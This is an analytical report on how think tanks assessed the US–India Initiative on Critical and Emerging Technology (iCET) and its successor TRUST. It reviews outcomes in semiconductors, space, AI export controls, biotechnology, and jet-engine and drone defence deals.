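# How think tanks and analysts judged the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)

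## What the initiative promised and how analysts measured it

The US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) was a framework for cooperation between the United States and India on advanced technology and defence manufacturing. It ran from May 2022 to early 2025. The two countries' national security advisers led it from their own offices, although ministries normally handle such work. Its subjects included semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum computing, space, telecommunications, biotechnology and jet engines. It was a standing forum for reaching deals, not a treaty, and its main meetings ended with a public factsheet listing commitments. The fullest outside assessment later measured the initiative against those lists.

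### From Tokyo to TRUST

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the iCET in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, on the day of a summit of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). It got little more than one bullet point in the White House's *Readout of President Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Modi of India* (2022). The Indian account, on the prime minister's website, PMIndia (2022), was more specific. It promised "outcome-oriented cooperation" and listed AI, quantum computing, 5G and 6G, biotechnology, space and semiconductors, but not defence.

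Biden's and Modi's national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, held the initiative's first formal meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. By then defence had become a major part of it. In the White House's factsheet from the meeting, *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023), the United States promised a quick review of General Electric's application to make jet engines jointly with India. The two sides also planned a defence industry roadmap, a body to coordinate quantum research and an industry task force on semiconductors. Much of the rest was less specific, with terms such as "promoting", "enhancing" and "exploring".

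Modi's state visit in June 2023 produced a longer and more concrete document, the White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India* (2023). It welcomed a plan by the American chipmaker Micron to invest up to $825 million in a $2.75 billion assembly and test plant in India, and a memorandum between General Electric and the state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics Limited on building F414 fighter engines. It also covered India's planned purchase of MQ-9B drones, a new forum on export controls called the Strategic Trade Dialogue, and INDUS-X, a network for defence start-ups, investors and the two militaries. The name iCET appears only once in the fifteen paragraphs on technology and defence, so anyone who uses the statement to judge the iCET is also judging much of the wider relationship.

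Sullivan and Doval had planned to meet again in New Delhi "later in 2023". Their deputies held a review that December, but Sullivan and Doval did not meet until 17 June 2024. The White House factsheet from that second meeting, *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024), added a biotechnology programme called Bio-X and more than $90 million over five years for joint university research.

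Their last meeting was on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2025), Sullivan briefed the Indian side on looser American rules for missile-related exports and announced steps towards removing Indian nuclear bodies from a restricted list. The accompanying White House document, *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025), contains a long list of achievements, but many entries are discussions that were still "advancing" or agreements the two sides were "working toward".

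On 13 February 2025 President Donald Trump and Modi launched TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. Their joint statement (PMIndia, 2025) presents TRUST as a new initiative and never mentions the iCET. The Wire's *What Key Issues Are Dropped From India-US Joint Statement* noted the omission and the striking similarity between the two initiatives. They cover almost all the same fields, so it is reasonable to call TRUST the iCET under another name, though neither leader described it that way.

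### What each government wanted

The two governments described the launch differently. *Visit of National Security Advisor to Washington DC* (2023), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, listed removing "regulatory restrictions, export controls and mobility barriers" as one aim of the iCET. Export controls are the licensing rules the US government uses to decide which technology may go abroad and to whom. The American factsheet has a nearly matching sentence about "regulatory barriers" and mobility but does not mention export controls. The closest it comes is a promise to work with Congress to lower barriers to exports of high-performance computing. The Indian ministry also reported an agreement to produce deliverables "within definitive timelines", a phrase that is not in the American text.

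The difference predated the announcement, according to *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (2024), by Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, and Konark Bhandari, a fellow there. India's National Security Council Secretariat consulted interested parties in 2021 and 2022 and came away wanting exemptions from American controls and lighter regulation. On the day of the announcement, one of the two authors was in Washington, where officials talked about semiconductors, quantum computing and telecommunications and mentioned export controls only in passing. Many in India later asked for a blanket waiver from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's licensing rules for military items, but American officials made it clear that India would not get one.

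In Washington, the pressing concern was China. Chaudhuri and Bhandari report that senior congressional staff increasingly asked what more India could do for the iCET, and they quote one analyst who wondered whether India could help the United States win a technological race with China. They say the Indian side mainly wanted economic development, factories for strategic technologies, and closer links between the two countries' engineers and firms.

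These aims are compatible, but the same result can be judged differently depending on which aim it is measured against. A chip-packaging plant in Gujarat is a success for India once it employs people and attracts suppliers. A sceptic in Congress would ask whether the plant reduces American dependence on China, and whether India would offer anything in return. The factsheets do not establish which aim to judge by, because both governments could sign a list of activities without agreeing on what the activities were for.

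### Tellis's "bad bet" and the "good bet"

At the launch, Sullivan called the iCET "a strategic bet", according to News India Times' *U.S. and India launch high-level defense and tech initiative* (2023). The best-known objection came three months later in Ashley Tellis's Foreign Affairs essay, *America's Bad Bet on India* (2023). Staniland (2023), in *2 recent pieces on Indian grand strategy*, called the essay an "eyebrow-raiser" because Tellis was a foremost proponent of closer ties. Tellis held a chair at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Carnegie India's parent body, and had served under George W. Bush, when he worked closely on the US–India civil nuclear deal, according to the podcast Grand Tamasha.

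Tellis argues that successive US administrations have built up India's strength on the assumption that India will help in a crisis with China, and he thinks it will not. India is much weaker than China and shares a long border with it, so it has strong reasons to stay out of a confrontation that does not threaten its own security. It wants American technology so that it can stand up to China by itself, and does not believe that accepting the technology obliges it to help in return. Tellis's criticism of the iCET itself is fairly mild. He sees it as an attempt to reverse the failure of the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative, an Obama-era scheme for joint weapons development, and warns that it guarantees no specific outcomes, since Washington controls the licences that many joint ventures will need. He has greater doubts that even a successful iCET would secure India's help against China.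 He advises Washington to keep helping India where that suits American interests, but to stop expecting a military coalition.

He later told Foreign Policy that the headline was "melodramatic" and overstated his case. Staniland, who had some sympathy with the argument, was unsure how much the bet depended on India aligning closely with Washington. A direct reply, Foreign Affairs' *America's Best Bet in the Indo-Pacific*, argued that India's population, economy and army make it uniquely suited to counterbalance China. The debate continued after the iCET, when Sullivan and his former colleague Kurt Campbell proposed a US–India alliance. StratNews Global's *India Won't Be America's Ally, and That's the Point* replied that no treaty would fully align India with the United States.

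Carnegie India's *India and the United States' Good Bet* (Bhandari, Singh and Chaudhuri 2023) appeared on 12 June 2023, ten days before the joint statement. Its title reads like an answer to Tellis's "bad bet", though the article does not name him. It calls the iCET "the best structured bet" between the two countries. The evidence it offers is mostly activity, including ministerial visits, workshops on export licences, a semiconductor memorandum and at least a dozen other official exchanges in three months. It concedes that the effects of this contact are almost impossible to measure. Much of the article looks ahead, proposing an iCET visa, a fund starting at $5 million a year and a rapid-reaction cell of American export-control officials to answer Indian firms' questions.

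The two pieces barely contradict each other. If every project on the June 2023 list had succeeded, the objection in *America's Bad Bet on India* would still stand, because its author never doubted that India would accept the technology. And an India that stayed out of a war over Taiwan could still be a good place to build engines. The pieces overlap on licensing. Tellis thought the American government's licensing decisions could determine whether the iCET succeeded, and Bhandari and colleagues called ITAR a "bugbear" for deeper cooperation. Licensing was the one disputed issue that an observer could check within a few years.

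### How Carnegie India measured delivery

In October 2024 Chaudhuri and Bhandari tried to check the initiative against its promises. They used the June 2023 joint statement as their template because they considered it the most detailed account of what the governments intended, and they quoted it at the start of each sector's section. They supplemented it with the separate American and Indian texts from the launch, the joint factsheet of June 2024 and a general US–India factsheet from September 2024.

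They then divided their findings into two kinds. The first was observable outcomes, which readers can compare with the stated intention and dispute. The second was momentum, meaning movement in areas with no clear outcome yet. They acknowledged that judgements of momentum cannot be quantified or falsified, and left readers to decide whether they were convincing. Their evidence came from interviews with officials and companies, notes from closed meetings, and their own involvement since the summer of 2022, which they likened to the anthropologist's "participant observation". Overall, they concluded that the iCET was delivering.

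They found nothing false in the joint statements, but acknowledge that negotiators have political reasons to "pad" them. Several of the largest items, including the engine and drone deals, predated the iCET. The authors count them anyway, because officials told them in 2022 that reviving stalled projects was part of its purpose. They think it is impossible to judge what would have happened to those projects without the iCET. They leave out quantum computing, critical minerals, clean energy and open telecommunications networks, cover defence only in part, and think a proper verdict would need five or ten years.

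The lack of a counterfactual matters most, because it means "delivering" can show only that things on the list happened, not that the iCET caused them. The choice of sectors also favours a positive verdict, since the authors covered the ones they already worked on, which were likely to be the ones where meetings were taking place. But the method could also miss successes. In June 2023 the United States pledged its best efforts to get C-DAC, an Indian computing centre, into an American research institute. The paper reports "no visibility" on that support, yet the June 2024 factsheet, one of the paper's benchmarks, welcomes C-DAC's membership.

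Carnegie India was close to the initiative it assessed. It co-hosts the Global Technology Summit with India's Ministry of External Affairs, and at the December 2022 summit it hosted the first large roundtable to set the iCET's agenda. A year later it ran a closed "Track 1.5" meeting on AI for officials, companies and outside experts. Its staff also spent two years working with about a dozen Indian space companies as they became involved in the initiative. Chaudhuri and Bhandari disclose nearly all of this, though they describe themselves as both "a participant of sorts" and observers "from the outside", two roles that are hard to combine. Their access gave them details that no factsheet could provide, but it also means that when they report that a workshop went well, they are often judging an event their own institution helped to organise. The paper gives much of the credit to the Ministry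 of External Affairs, Carnegie India's partner in the summit, and suggests that the ministry take a larger formal role.

Three people who had not written the text reviewed it, including Tellis and Arun Singh, co-author of the "good bet" article. Chaudhuri later followed the successor initiative too, and set out policy recommendations for it in *100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (2025).

### The missing dates

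Soon after the launch, ORF's *iCET*, an essay from the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, had made a different complaint, that the initiative did not yet have "time-defined benchmarks" to measure it against. The essay compared it with AUKUS, the 2021 defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose members planned trials of undersea robots for 2023 and of quantum navigation by 2025.

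The comparison with AUKUS sets a demanding standard, as ORF more or less admits. The AUKUS countries have shared intelligence for decades, and ORF expected India to receive far more technology than it contributed. ORF also criticised India's research spending, at about 0.7 per cent of GDP, and a budget that gave private defence research less than the government had promised. The essay draws on published agreements, budget figures and other analysts' work, with no sign of the access that Carnegie India had.

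The criticism about dates was largely right, and it stayed right for most sectors. The January 2023 factsheet set a one-year deadline for bringing American and Indian space companies together. The June 2023 statement added a framework for human spaceflight by the end of 2023 and, in 2024, a joint mission to the International Space Station and the launch of the NISAR radar satellite. These dated commitments were all in space. For the engine deal, the two leaders promised only to work "expeditiously".

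Whether a commitment had a date affected what analysts could find. Chaudhuri and Bhandari could report that NISAR was running late because the statement had named a year for it. The engine deal still had no contract sixteen months after the memorandum, but they saw nothing to suggest that it was "off-track". Trump and Modi set more dates in February 2025, including an end-of-year deadline to produce a roadmap for American-built AI infrastructure in India.

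## Promises and results in chips, space, AI and biotechnology

### The Micron plant

The largest chip project in the June 2023 joint statement was Micron's plant at Sanand, in Gujarat, which packages and tests memory chips from wafers made at the company's factories elsewhere. According to Micron (2023), the plant would be built in two phases and cost $2.75 billion in total. India's central government would pay half and the state of Gujarat a fifth, leaving Micron with up to $825 million. The first phase would start operating in late 2024, and construction of the second, of similar size, would start towards the second half of the decade.

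In October 2024 Chaudhuri and Bhandari reported that construction of Micron's plant in Sanand, Gujarat, had started in September 2023 and that the plant would probably be ready by 2025. It opened on 28 February 2026, more than a year after the original date, and Micron (2026) announced that commercial production had begun. In September 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the plant could already produce more memory than India's laptop market needs and was shipping to customers worldwide (Kumar 2026, *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand, Gujarat*). He expected output to rise from tens of millions of chips in 2026 to hundreds of millions in 2027.

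The plant is operating, though only the first of its two phases has opened. It is harder to check whether Micron has created the up to 5,000 direct jobs it promised, because Mehrotra's figure of more than 7,000 workers in India includes engineering centres in Hyderabad and Bengaluru.

The Indian government's speed impressed Chaudhuri and Bhandari most. A multinational can ask the Indian tax authorities to agree in advance how they will tax its international transactions, which spares it years of uncertainty and audits. Micron got such an agreement in under six months, while comparable ones take up to six years. The government also opened its chip subsidies to assembly and test plants as well as factories that make chips from scratch, and exempted the industry's imported equipment and inputs from duties.

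### Did the iCET bring Micron to India?

Chaudhuri and Bhandari state that investments like Micron's "are not a direct result of the iCET", and they accept that experts who give the initiative almost no credit may be right. Yet they conclude their discussion of chips by saying that the iCET "has delivered" and played an important part in these investments. They argue that it improved the climate between the two countries, which revived old projects, helped to produce the quick tax agreement and gave companies the confidence to invest.

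The timing offers little support for this. When Micron announced the plant in June 2023, it said it had been talking to Indian officials for more than a year, with the India Semiconductor Mission (the government's chip-subsidy agency) and Gujarat in the lead. The talks had therefore begun by June 2022, at least seven months before the iCET's first formal meeting. The same dates weaken a second explanation in the Carnegie India paper, that Micron needed somewhere new after a Chinese regulator declared its products a security risk in May 2023. The wider dispute between Washington and Beijing may well have led Micron to look for other sites, but its talks with India began about a year before that ruling.

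The public money was also Indian, since Micron, the Indian government and the state of Gujarat covered the whole cost. The subsidy was open to companies from any country, including CG Semi, which started commercial production in the same town in July 2026. Its plant was the third in India to begin operating that year, according to *India launches third semiconductor plant as CG Semi begins commercial production* (Hsiao, 2026). *CG Semi G2 plant will start production by October-November 2027* (Kumar, 2026) lists its owners as India's CG Power, Renesas of Japan and Stars Microelectronics of Thailand. The project had no American partner and reached production about four months after Micron's.

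Chaudhuri and Bhandari reply that Micron went first and made India look less risky. The Indian cabinet approved the CG plant and two other chip projects in February 2024, eight months after Micron's announcement. Micron could plausibly have helped CG Semi in this way, but that leaves open whether the iCET helped Micron.

The tax agreement is the best remaining evidence that the iCET made a difference. The two national security advisers' offices coordinated on the project, and offices of that rank can get a tax department to act faster. But the prime minister's office was also watching the project, and the paper quotes no official who says the tax authorities moved faster because of the iCET. Checking whether chip companies from other countries got agreements just as fast would help show whether it did speed them up.

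The plant therefore counts as "delivery" only in a narrow sense, and it is weak evidence that the iCET worked, though good evidence for India's chip policy. The two leaders "welcomed" a company's announcement, and the company did most of what it had announced, with Indian subsidies.

Some economists also doubt the policy. Chaudhuri and Bhandari cite the view that joining a subsidy race could be "ruinous" for India because chip plants employ few people. Micron's announced figures put the public contribution at about $385,000 per direct job. Chaudhuri and Bhandari reply that the subsidies are partly a geopolitical bet, and they predicted that India would attract eight to ten packaging plants by 2026. In *Repairing the Breach*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, Curtis, Martyn and Gupta (2026) count ten approved chip projects of all kinds, so the prediction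 was only slightly high.

### Lam's 60,000 engineers

Lam Research, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, proposed to train 60,000 Indian engineers with software that simulates a chip factory. The joint statement set no deadline. *The Strategic Convergence of the U.S.-India Innovation Partnership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives the period as ten years, an average of 6,000 engineers a year. Chaudhuri and Bhandari learned from interviews that about 2,800 students would take part in 2024.

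These students learn from university lecturers, whom the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru trains for about a month. The lecturers then start their own courses using software that Lam donates. Lam valued two years of licences at nearly $29 million, according to Businessworld. EdTechReview reported that 20 of the more than 75 universities that registered had won places. IISc's guide for them, *Semiconductor Skills Development through SEMulator3D*, sets a target of 100 students a year for each university. At that rate, 20 universities would need thirty years to train 60,000 people, so the programme has to triple in size to finish in ten.

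The programme also needs more money, because the Indian government has funded it only until December 2026. If the funding continues, IISc and Lam will carry on for ten years "or till 60000 students are trained", so the programme could end without training that many. It was still running in the summer of 2026, when IISc scheduled another round of training for lecturers. Each university must send in a list of its students every semester, so a running total would be easy to publish.

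Lam's commercial plans now far exceed anything in the factsheets. In 2023 it planned a 2.36 billion rupee ($28 million) engineering and testing site in Karnataka. In September 2026 it announced investment of about 100 billion rupees over several years, including a factory for silicon components, according to IANS's *US-based Lam Research to invest Rs 10,000 crore for silicon component manufacturing* (2026).

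### The Space Force plant and the second study

In September 2024 Biden and Modi announced a chip factory that would serve both countries' armed forces. The partners are two Indian companies, Bharat Semi and 3rdiTech, and the US Space Force. The plant would make infrared, gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips, which suit sensors and high-power electronics better than ordinary silicon. The iCET can more plausibly be credited with this agreement than with Micron's plant, because the American government is a named partner and is working with Indian firms on technology it would have withheld from them a few years earlier.

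So far, though, there is little more than the agreement. Chaudhuri and Bhandari warned that the factory would take time. About a year later, CSIS's *Sustaining Momentum in U.S.-India Technology Ties* still described its output in the future tense. In March 2026, Curtis and colleagues listed it as a partnership without mentioning production.

The Indian plant could run into the same problems as an earlier American scheme. From the mid-2000s the Pentagon bought secure chips from approved "trusted foundries", but in 2020 its officials judged that the scheme had failed. People who had worked on it gave Chaudhuri and Bhandari three reasons: military orders never exceeded 2 per cent of any foundry's sales, the accreditation paperwork put off the biggest manufacturers, and many suppliers had no guarantee of repeat business. Chaudhuri and Bhandari think the Indian plant has the balance right because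 it will also sell to commercial customers, for uses such as 6G networks and high-speed trains, but it still has to find those customers.

Chaudhuri and Bhandari criticize Washington most sharply for wanting a second assessment of India's chip industry. After the first iCET meeting in January 2023, industry associations from both countries assessed how ready India was for chip manufacturing. In September 2024 the State Department agreed to work with India through a fund for secure chip supply chains, but wanted a "comprehensive assessment" of the Indian industry before anyone could use the money. Chaudhuri and Bhandari ask why India needed both, and say the second would bring back the bureaucracy that the iCET was meant to avoid.

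They are right about the delay. But the State Department follows the same practice in other countries, as they acknowledge, and it had reason to want its own study because industry associations represent companies that stand to gain from the fund. A government might reasonably hesitate to spend public money on their word alone.

### Space

The June 2023 statement promised two missions for 2024, but both took place in the summer of 2025, after Biden had left office and the iCET had become TRUST. On 25 June Shubhanshu Shukla, an Indian Air Force pilot, left Florida for the International Space Station on a commercial flight run by the American company Axiom Space. He was the first Indian to visit the station and returned on 15 July. NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA and the Indian space agency ISRO built together to track changes in the Earth's surface, launched from Sriharikota in southern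 India on 30 July.

Chaudhuri and Bhandari had expected NISAR to launch in early 2025. Work on its radar antenna had taken longer than planned, and in late 2024 the satellite was in the United States for treatment to protect it from temperature changes in orbit. The two agencies had agreed to build NISAR in 2014, eight years before the iCET, and the delay was an engineering problem that security advisers could not have fixed. The iCET deserves more credit for Shukla's flight, because the commitment was made during the initiative. An agreement on human spaceflight, promised for the end of 2023, was complete by June 2024. Chaudhuri and Bhandari could confirm then that the two sides had found a carrier for the flight, but were unsure how far the astronauts' training had progressed.

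The clearest case of the iCET changing a decision is the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. India became the 27th country to sign them, in June 2023. The following month, a senior official told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that India would not have signed without the iCET. The claim is believable, although the official is anonymous and was praising a government initiative. Talks had been under way since 2022, signing required almost nothing of India, and only a political decision remained, which is where pressure from the top is most useful. Chaudhuri and Bhandari call it "less than clear" what the accords will do for India, beyond providing a basis for sharing scientific data.

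Indian space companies gained less from the plans than the factsheets might suggest. In January 2023 the two governments agreed to bring them into a NASA programme that pays companies to carry equipment to the Moon, with contracts worth up to $2.6 billion through 2028. Only American firms can hold those contracts, so an Indian company can take part only as a partner. Chaudhuri and Bhandari found one such arrangement, a memorandum between the Indian rocket maker Skyroot and ispace, a contractor in the programme. They are more enthusiastic about the growth of Indian space start-ups in general, but date it to India's 2020 decision to open the sector to private companies, and say the iCET "happened to coincide" with this.

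### AI and American controls

The AI commitments of June 2023 were small. The two governments launched a $2 million grant programme to develop and commercialise AI and quantum technologies, and agreed to work together on responsible AI. Biden also repeated January's promise on exports of high-performance computing. Sixteen months later, Chaudhuri and Bhandari had "not seen much happen" apart from Track 1.5 meetings.

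CSIS takes a much more favourable view, largely because it counts private investment. Its "measurable outcomes" of the iCET, TRUST and other forums include the data centres that American companies are planning in India. Private investment has grown since. Curtis and colleagues put the AI and data-centre investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google at $67.5 billion, more than 30,000 times the grant programme. Google has broken ground on a $15 billion site in Visakhapatnam, according to *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, an article by Jaishankar and Bean from ORF America, the Observer Research Foundation's affiliate in Washington.

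These investments are real, but like Micron's plant, they are hard to credit to the iCET. Jaishankar and Bean say several of them benefited from Indian tax breaks, large subsidies and a better energy supply. In February 2026 India added a 21-year tax moratorium for data centres. India's many customers and engineers also give the companies their own reasons to build there.

American export policy moved against Biden's promise. Indian officials and companies had foreseen the risk. When reports appeared in 2024 that Washington might restrict China's and Russia's access to advanced AI models, people in India asked Chaudhuri and Bhandari, "Could this happen to us?" On 13 January 2025, a week after Sullivan and Doval's last meeting, the US Commerce Department announced worldwide export controls known as the AI diffusion rule. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost without limit,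 while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all. India was in the large group in between. The rule capped most countries in that group at roughly 50,000 top-end chips each through 2027, although trusted buyers could apply for more. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run.

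The cap never took effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Even so, Washington had put India in the same category as most of the world after two years of high-level technology talks under the iCET.

In 2026 a second dispute arose, over access to AI models. India was among the first countries to get expanded access to Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Within the same month the White House used export controls to block all foreign access to Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models, with no exemption for India despite its standing as a technology partner. Jaishankar and Bean argued that the decision raised doubts about how reliable a partner the United States was and how far India should depend on American AI.

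India also creates obstacles. Jaishankar and Bean report that import approvals for AI hardware can take four or five months, even though the field regularly replaces its processors, and that approvals for undersea cable equipment can take eight. They want the two governments to start a new dialogue on digital trade and export controls, which suggests they consider the existing channels inadequate.

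### Biotechnology

In June 2023 the leaders asked their governments to extend cooperation to biotechnology but named no project. Bio-X followed in June 2024, though that month's factsheet described it only as a way to combine the two countries' programmes and make their industries more competitive. Chaudhuri and Bhandari found plenty of activity around it, including workshops in San Diego and meetings organised by the US National Academies, but "no one umbrella" under which researchers, investors and regulators could meet. They proposed an annual summit with joint research challenges, modelled on the defence start-up network INDUS-X, and hoped the first would take place in early 2025.

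CSIS is again more positive, citing the first joint call for research proposals from the US National Science Foundation and India's Department of Biotechnology, and Bio-5, a consortium on medicine supply that also includes South Korea, Japan and the European Commission. The research call is a concrete result, since it pays for joint work. There is much less evidence for the larger claim that the partners are already restructuring pharmaceutical supply chains. Curtis and colleagues report that India still depends on China for 65 to 70 per cent of the intermediate chemicals it uses to make medicines. In March 2026 they were still urging the two governments to set up a pharmaceutical resilience scheme with production in both countries.

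The purpose of Bio-X remains unclear. CSIS describes it as a link between research and industry in molecular communication and bio-nano technologies, whereas Curtis and colleagues connect it with more reliable production of drug ingredients and biologics. These aims are quite different, and until the two governments say which one they want Bio-X to pursue, no one can tell whether it is succeeding.

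## Why defence deals and technology transfer stalled

### The first attempt

In 2012, ten years before the iCET, the two governments set up the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative (DTTI) to develop weapons together rather than only trade them. Officials formed working groups on air, land and naval systems, aircraft carriers and jet engines, but the groups produced almost nothing. Cooperation on jet engines stopped in 2019. The governments revamped the DTTI that year and picked new projects in 2021, but Rajeev (2026), in *India-US Defence Partnership*, saw little progress five years later.

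Rajeev, a senior analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, blames a lack of strategic direction. Some proposals, such as those for ground combat vehicles, clashed with equipment India was already developing. India also asked for technology that Washington considered highly sensitive, and the American companies that owned it had little commercial reason to share it. Aircraft carriers looked like the most promising area. Washington had reportedly agreed to release an electromagnetic aircraft launch system for India's second home-built carrier, although India had not yet decided what that carrier should be able to do. Nearly ten years later, the United States was offering only an older catapult.

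The iCET's main defence project avoided one of these mistakes. India had designed a fighter, the Tejas Mark 2, around General Electric's F414 engine, so it clearly needed the engine. But the iCET did little to change what General Electric stood to gain or lose by sharing its technology.

### The F414 engine

GE Aerospace (2023), General Electric's aviation business, announced the memorandum with Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL) on 22 June 2023 and described joint production in India as "potential". The American government then moved fast, notifying Congress of the planned export that summer. The deal had cleared Congress by the end of August, about ten weeks after the memorandum. An export of this kind does not need a vote of approval and can go ahead unless both houses pass a resolution against it.

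Washington had now agreed in principle that GE could share the technology, but this did not oblige GE to share any particular part of it or settle what India would pay. By July 2024 the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi (CAPS 2024) was complaining of American "arm twisting" over the engine. In February 2025 a GE source told Janes, the defence publisher, that both governments were still reviewing the technical discussions. The companies had not agreed which technologies HAL would get, and planned to discuss prices only once they had.

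HAL's chairman, D K Sunil, later said that talks on transferring 80 per cent of the technology were "more or less over". He expected a contract by March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *India-US Deal to Produce F-414 Jet Engines to be Sealed By March*. Yet in December 2025 The Tribune's *India-US military tech ties need a reset* described uncertainty in New Delhi about whether the US administration would approve the transfer. March passed without a contract. On 14 April 2026 GE Aerospace and HAL announced that they had agreed on "technical matters", according to The Tribune's *GE Aerospace, HAL make significant progress regarding co-production of F414 jet engines*. They did not say which technologies the agreement covered.

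According to The Wire, the 80 per cent transfer probably excludes the manufacture of single-crystal turbine blades, the coatings that protect parts from heat, and the design of the combustor and the high-pressure turbine. These largely determine an engine's thrust, fuel consumption and lifespan. GE would also keep control of the engine's digital control system. HAL could therefore still need GE for any major upgrade, even after building F414s for decades.

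In June 2026 a dispute over price became public. GE reportedly wanted well over 200 crore rupees (more than $21 million) for each F414, where India had expected to pay 70 to 80 crore (about $8 million). Reports differ on which engines the increase covers. The Wire links it to the talks with HAL. The Tribune's *Advanced combat aircraft project faces hurdle over costly GE engines* links it to a separate, small order of finished engines for prototypes of the Advanced Medium Combat Aircraft (AMCA), a stealth fighter that India is developing. Its sources distinguish that order from the HAL talks. Deccan Chronicle's *India's 5th Generation Fighter Jet Programme Hits Roadblock* (2026) and a Carnegie India video, *AMCA Engine Price Escalation, LCA Mk2 & Navy's Triple Induction* (2026), also link the increase to the prototypes.

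The Tribune's version is more convincing because it has more support and explains how the two negotiations differ. The price of a few engines for test aircraft is also a poor guide to the price of a long production run. However, the newspaper's estimate that the engines could cost 3,500 to 3,800 crore rupees per aircraft looks wrong, because that is far too much for two engines even at the higher price. It would buy about 15 engines, the number The Wire says the whole prototype programme needs.

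The talks with HAL also have money problems. According to The Wire, GE wants India to invest about $800 million in a production line, and questions about intellectual property and export controls remain open despite the technical agreement. In the summer, The Tribune expected the commercial talks to last several more months. Neither company had announced a contract by early December 2026, almost three and a half years after the memorandum.

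GE has a strong negotiating position because India has planned three fighters around the F414: the Tejas Mark 2, the first version of the AMCA and a naval jet. Switching engines would mean redesigning and retesting all three. The Indian Air Force has little time for that, because it has 29 fighter squadrons against an authorised 42 and is projected to have about 25 by 2030. India's definite need for the engine kept this project going when the DTTI's projects had faded, but it also weakened India's negotiating position.

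### The F404, a different engine with different problems

The F414 is easy to confuse with the F404, a smaller GE engine for an earlier fighter, the Tejas Mark 1A. HAL ordered 99 F404s for $716 million in 2021, before iCET existed. It is buying them finished, so the order requires no negotiation over technology transfer.

GE's F404 engines for the Tejas Mk1A still came late. The first arrived in March 2025, a year after HAL was due to deliver the first aircraft. Rana (2026) reported in *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters* that only six had arrived by May 2026 and that one of those had failed its inspection. HAL has claimed damages from GE for the delays. GE had to restart production of this version of the engine, according to Outlook Business' *HAL gets more GE firepower as F404 engine production restarts*.

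Deliveries then sped up. Five more engines due by 31 December would bring the 2026 total to 20, according to Hindustan Times' *GE Aerospace to deliver 5 more engines for LCA Mk-1A* (2026). Despite the delays, HAL ordered another 113 F404s in November 2025 for delivery between 2027 and 2032, according to IANS's *HAL signs pact with General Electric for 113 jet engines* (2025).

The late delivery of F404 engines is poor evidence that Washington withholds technology, because the fault lay mainly with GE's production. American Seahawk helicopters have been late too. India ordered 24 for delivery by 2024 and was still waiting for six in December 2025, a delay The Tribune blames on supply chains and manufacturing bottlenecks.

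### Drones and start-ups

The largest defence purchase in the June 2023 joint statement did go through. In October 2024 India signed a contract of about $3.5 to 4 billion for 31 MQ-9B drones, 15 for the navy and eight each for the army and air force. Deliveries should begin around 2029. The Wire dates the first serious discussions to 2017–18, so the purchase took six or seven years to agree, most of them before the iCET began.

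The drone deal was still easier to close than the F414 deal because General Atomics, the manufacturer, did not have to teach an Indian company how to make the drone. The contract provides for maintenance in India but, according to The Wire, not for local assembly or any meaningful transfer of core technology. Rajeev, however, lists the drones among the two countries' joint production ventures. He also lists jet engines, Stryker armoured vehicles and Javelin anti-tank missiles, which is premature. The F414 engine has no contract, and the news report he links to for the Stryker and the Javelin describes talks. In 2026, The Wire found no concrete result for the Stryker or the Javelin.

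INDUS-X, a network for defence start-ups launched in June 2023, was a cheaper approach. The two defence establishments set technical challenges and awarded cash prizes for the best solutions. INDUS-X also held regular summits where founders could meet investors, researchers and military officers. Rajeev reports that Indian start-ups received almost $1.2 million in the first year. He considers INDUS-X and the 2023 defence industry roadmap more successful than the DTTI, partly because they involved companies and universities, while the DTTI relied on governments. He also thinks the two countries' aims have converged, since both now expect long wars and want industries that can supply them.

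The prizes may well have helped small companies, but they total about a three-thousandth of the price of the drones. A start-up with a working prototype needs investment and then an order from one of the two militaries. By late 2024, INDUS-X still had no joint fund to provide that investment.

### How far American licences are to blame

Indian officials and companies often blame American export controls for such results. ITAR, the State Department's rules for military items, also covers technical data and training, so the F414 plan needed approval under it. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial goods that could have military uses and some less sensitive military items. An exception in the EAR, Strategic Trade Authorization tier 1 (STA-1), lets American companies send many controlled items to close partners without applying for a licence each time.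 India gained STA-1 status in 2018.

The system is a burden. Chaudhuri and Bhandari describe 800-page applications that several agencies have to review, with no single office handling the whole process. A large company like GE can afford the lawyers this takes, but a start-up from an INDUS-X challenge probably cannot. India has no general ITAR waiver and is not covered by the looser rules that apply to Australia and the United Kingdom under AUKUS.

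The trade figures make the problem look much smaller. Bhandari (2024), in *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls*, used Commerce Department data for 2022, the latest then available. Of about $47.2 billion in American exports to India that year, only $187.4 million, or 0.4 per cent, was shipped under a Commerce licence, and another $444.2 million under a licence exception. Chaudhuri and Bhandari put the share of licence applications refused at about 1 per cent. India also made little use of its existing STA-1 status, which allows some controlled goods to be exported to it without an individual licence. Trade under STA-1 in 2022 was $7.7 million for India, compared with $1.3 billion for other countries.

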